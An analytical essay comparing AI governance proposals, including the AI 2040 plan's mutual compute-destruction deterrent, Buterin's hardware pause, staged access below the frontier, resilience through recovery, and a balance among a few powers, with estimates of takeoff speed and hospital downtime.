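Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan holds back software while chips keep accumulating. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks, or 25 times as fast. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day, or about 600 times as fast. Buterin's pause has a milder version of the problem. If factories kept making chips for two years at the rate the plan assumes for the early 2030s, an explosion afterwards would be nine or ten times as fast.

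The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Chips also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. If one country cheats, the other destroys its data centers.

Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out this threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from striking first. Here the same fear would stop China from punishing an American breach, because it would lose its own data centers in return. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, to keep the United States from quickly rebuilding. The threat is believable only while leaders on both sides think that a fast takeoff would be worse than these losses. If each new American president had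 an 80 percent chance of thinking so, the chance that three in a row did would be about 51 percent.

Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, by stopping the growth of computing power and improving software slowly. Much less computing power would pile up, but new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and bigger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller, cleverer ones. Forethought mainly argues that governments could add chips later if software proved too dangerous, but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy chips and factories.

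Waiting longer is another option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people can develop it safely, potentially for decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, an agreement is unlikely to last that long. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Cheaters could also use the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss, and AI Futures Project estimates that those chips would take somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

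Plan A would spread AI quite widely, but authority over AI much less widely. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that the scenario has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. Countries prohibit a training method if a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe, so the United States and China would largely decide. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". One of the plan's authors replied that the group would welcome a better structure, and that even muddling through with public research would be better than the present situation.

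The plan also depends on governments capable of carrying it out. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China is good at directing firms and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits, while the United States has the opposite strengths. The scenario team puts the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo cites a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe.

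### Wide access below the frontier

Developers could publish older models and restrict the newest. Adaptation buffers and staged access for security researchers already do this for a few months at a time. A permanent version would weaken the condition that every capability spreads quickly, but somebody would have to decide which models to restrict, and the gap between restricted and published models would have to stay small.

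If progress sped up, a fixed delay would let the gap grow, so regulators could instead fix the gap at, say, two doublings of capability. The delay would then be eight months if capability doubled every four months, but only two months if it doubled every month, which would leave defenders little time. This proposal therefore depends on a slow takeoff even more than the original strategy does.

Regulators could also restrict particular abilities. In the AI 2040 scenario, the systems that governments release to the public are deliberately made bad at AI research. People could use them widely in medicine or law without being able to start an intelligence explosion, though they would still depend on others to build the next generation of models.

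The gap in model access between a company's staff and its customers also matters. The AI Futures Project wants governments to limit it, and *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* supports this part of the plan while opposing most of the rest. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power for customers and 20 percent for research. That would slow the leading companies and widen access to their models.

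Wide access below the frontier doesn't make the frontier more open. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, thinks open-weight models are unlikely to change much in the industry that builds the most advanced models, because newcomers lack the computing power. Businesses that build on those models may become more competitive, however. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open-weight models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is weaker for production, because a programmer can improve open-source software on an ordinary computer, while training a successor to a frontier model takes many expensive chips.

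Konwinski (2026) worries in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that limits adopted for safety will let a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and doesn't want openness at any cost. The proposed remedy is a shared research base with enough money to compete. That would add a developer at the frontier, but someone would still have to enforce the safety limits, and the limits would have to bind foreign developers too. If Chinese companies kept publishing models a few months behind the frontier, American rules could not create a longer delay.

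### Recovering instead of blocking everything

Resilience is a lower standard than defense keeping pace, because it allows some attacks to succeed as long as society limits the damage and recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on resilience, recommending incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a diverse market for models. They oppose relying on nonproliferation because a single leaked model could defeat it. Nonproliferation also pushes many users onto a few models, so one flaw can expose all of them, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. They would rather place defenses at the targets of attacks, for example by filtering phishing emails instead of trying to keep every model from writing them.

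*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it, and remedying the damage. If someone planned to attack a hospital's computers, criminal penalties might discourage them, updated software might block the attack, and offline backups would let the hospital restore its records.

A simple model shows how far recovery can replace defense. Suppose successful attacks hit a working hospital network $\lambda$ times a year, and each takes $R$ years to repair. The network is then down for a fraction of the time equal to

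$$\frac{\lambda R}{1+\lambda R}$$

If a hospital is attacked once a year and takes a month to repair its systems, they are down about 8 percent of the time. If AI raises the number of attacks to twelve a year, they are down half the time. Cutting repairs to about two and a half days would bring downtime back to about 8 percent. Repairing faster may well be easier than blocking twelve new kinds of attack, because a good backup works whatever the attacker did.

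Resilience greatly relaxes the defense condition for most cyberattacks, because damaged systems can be restored from backups. It relaxes the condition very little for engineered diseases, because people who die in a pandemic can't be brought back. Relying on resilience also adds the condition that every attack must leave enough of society intact to rebuild.

Somebody also has to pay for preparations before they are needed. Buterin suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe. A water company would then have a reason to replace its old control systems, although a small one might go bankrupt instead. He notes that decentralized technology is often hard to fund because no central owner can charge for it. He is testing a remedy in which jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a result, and competing AI models extend their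 judgments to thousands of other comparisons. This might pay for open-source vaccine designs, but installing air filters in the world's buildings would need far more money than such schemes have handled.

Resilience fits a decentralized strategy better than the other proposals do. Hospitals, towns and software projects can each prepare without asking permission, and courts can enforce liability without controlling who has AI.

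### A few powers in balance

A supporter could also give up wide distribution and settle for a few states or companies strong enough to check one another. No single actor would be in charge still, but most people would depend on one of those few.

Companies check each other's power less effectively than states do. A government can quietly order the companies on its territory to change their models, as the *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns, so five frontier companies in one country may act as a single power in a crisis. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes that mid-sized economies form a partnership to compete with the United States and China, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. It argues that their pooled computing power could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would probably require much more investment.

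A third power makes it harder for one country to dominate, but it can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Two countries can each place their data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought suggests that if Europe joins them, it might put some of its data centers near the United States and others near China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's data centers alone, so it would have to trust China to help, but China and Europe could instead start an intelligence explosion together.

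The balance may also last only as long as the agreement behind it. Forethought reports that in 2040 under Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Countries also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal. If the data centers were destroyed, these chips would survive, and the United States would hold 80 percent of what remained, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent.

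A small group of powers might also agree to keep everyone else out. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one commenter argues that any plan for sharing power has a close variant in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that those governments would always prefer the variant. A plan author replies that a consortium of several governments, some of them democratic, would still be much less bad than one global dictator. This is not a reason to prefer a few powers to many.

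| Proposal | Condition relaxed | Condition added | Is the result decentralized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's hardware pause | Slow takeoff | International bodies stay independent and use their veto well | Mostly, though any signing body can stop most AI |
| AI 2040 plan | Slow takeoff | The United States and China can inspect each other and would carry out a ruinous threat | Many companies have strong AI, but two states hold most of the authority |
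| Access below the frontier | Fast diffusion | Someone sets a line that foreign developers also respect, and the gap stays small | Only below the line |
| Resilience | Defense keeping pace | Society can recover from every attack, and someone pays to prepare | Yes |
| Balance among a few | Fast diffusion | The powers stay close, watch one another and don't collude | Between the powers, but not within them |

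### Hardening with or without limits

Critics of resilience argue that it fails unless governments also limit who gets dangerous models. Each new open-weight model can make attacks stronger, while protections already installed stay the same. At half coverage, Buterin's three measures against airborne disease would barely stop the original Covid virus. If an attacker designed a virus twice as infectious, coverage would have to rise to about three-quarters. Builders can reach that level eventually, but not within the few months before the next model appears.

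Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models partly for this reason. One commenter expected terrorists to engineer pandemics without the ban. A plan author agreed that they probably would eventually, but said the plan would still work acceptably without it, because hardening in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes until robots had made people less dependent on the natural environment. So even a plan author isn't sure the ban is essential, though this was a quick reply in a comment thread, not a detailed argument.

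Defenders of decentralization reply that enforcing limits creates the central power they wanted to avoid. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that governments could read most of what passes through AI systems that businesses and political campaigns would run on. The plan lets some AI companies keep no record of conversations, but caps this fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a millionth of its cap on use without that protection. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules mainly cover AI chips, which cost around $40,000 each, rather than phones and laptops. That eases concerns about people's own devices, but the objection is about the data centers those devices rely on.

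Open-weight models offer some protection against this kind of surveillance because a medium-sized company can run one on its own servers. People who never run one may also benefit, as they do from strong encryption, because they can switch if they come to distrust their provider and because people who have already switched don't stand out as suspects.

The critics have the better argument about engineered diseases, from which society may not recover, but the defenders are more convincing about most cyberattacks. This suggests limiting only a few biological abilities and leaving the rest of AI open. Regulators would then need to test for those abilities instead of monitoring how everyone uses AI. But for open-weight models, the limits would work only if users couldn't restore the abilities by retraining the models.
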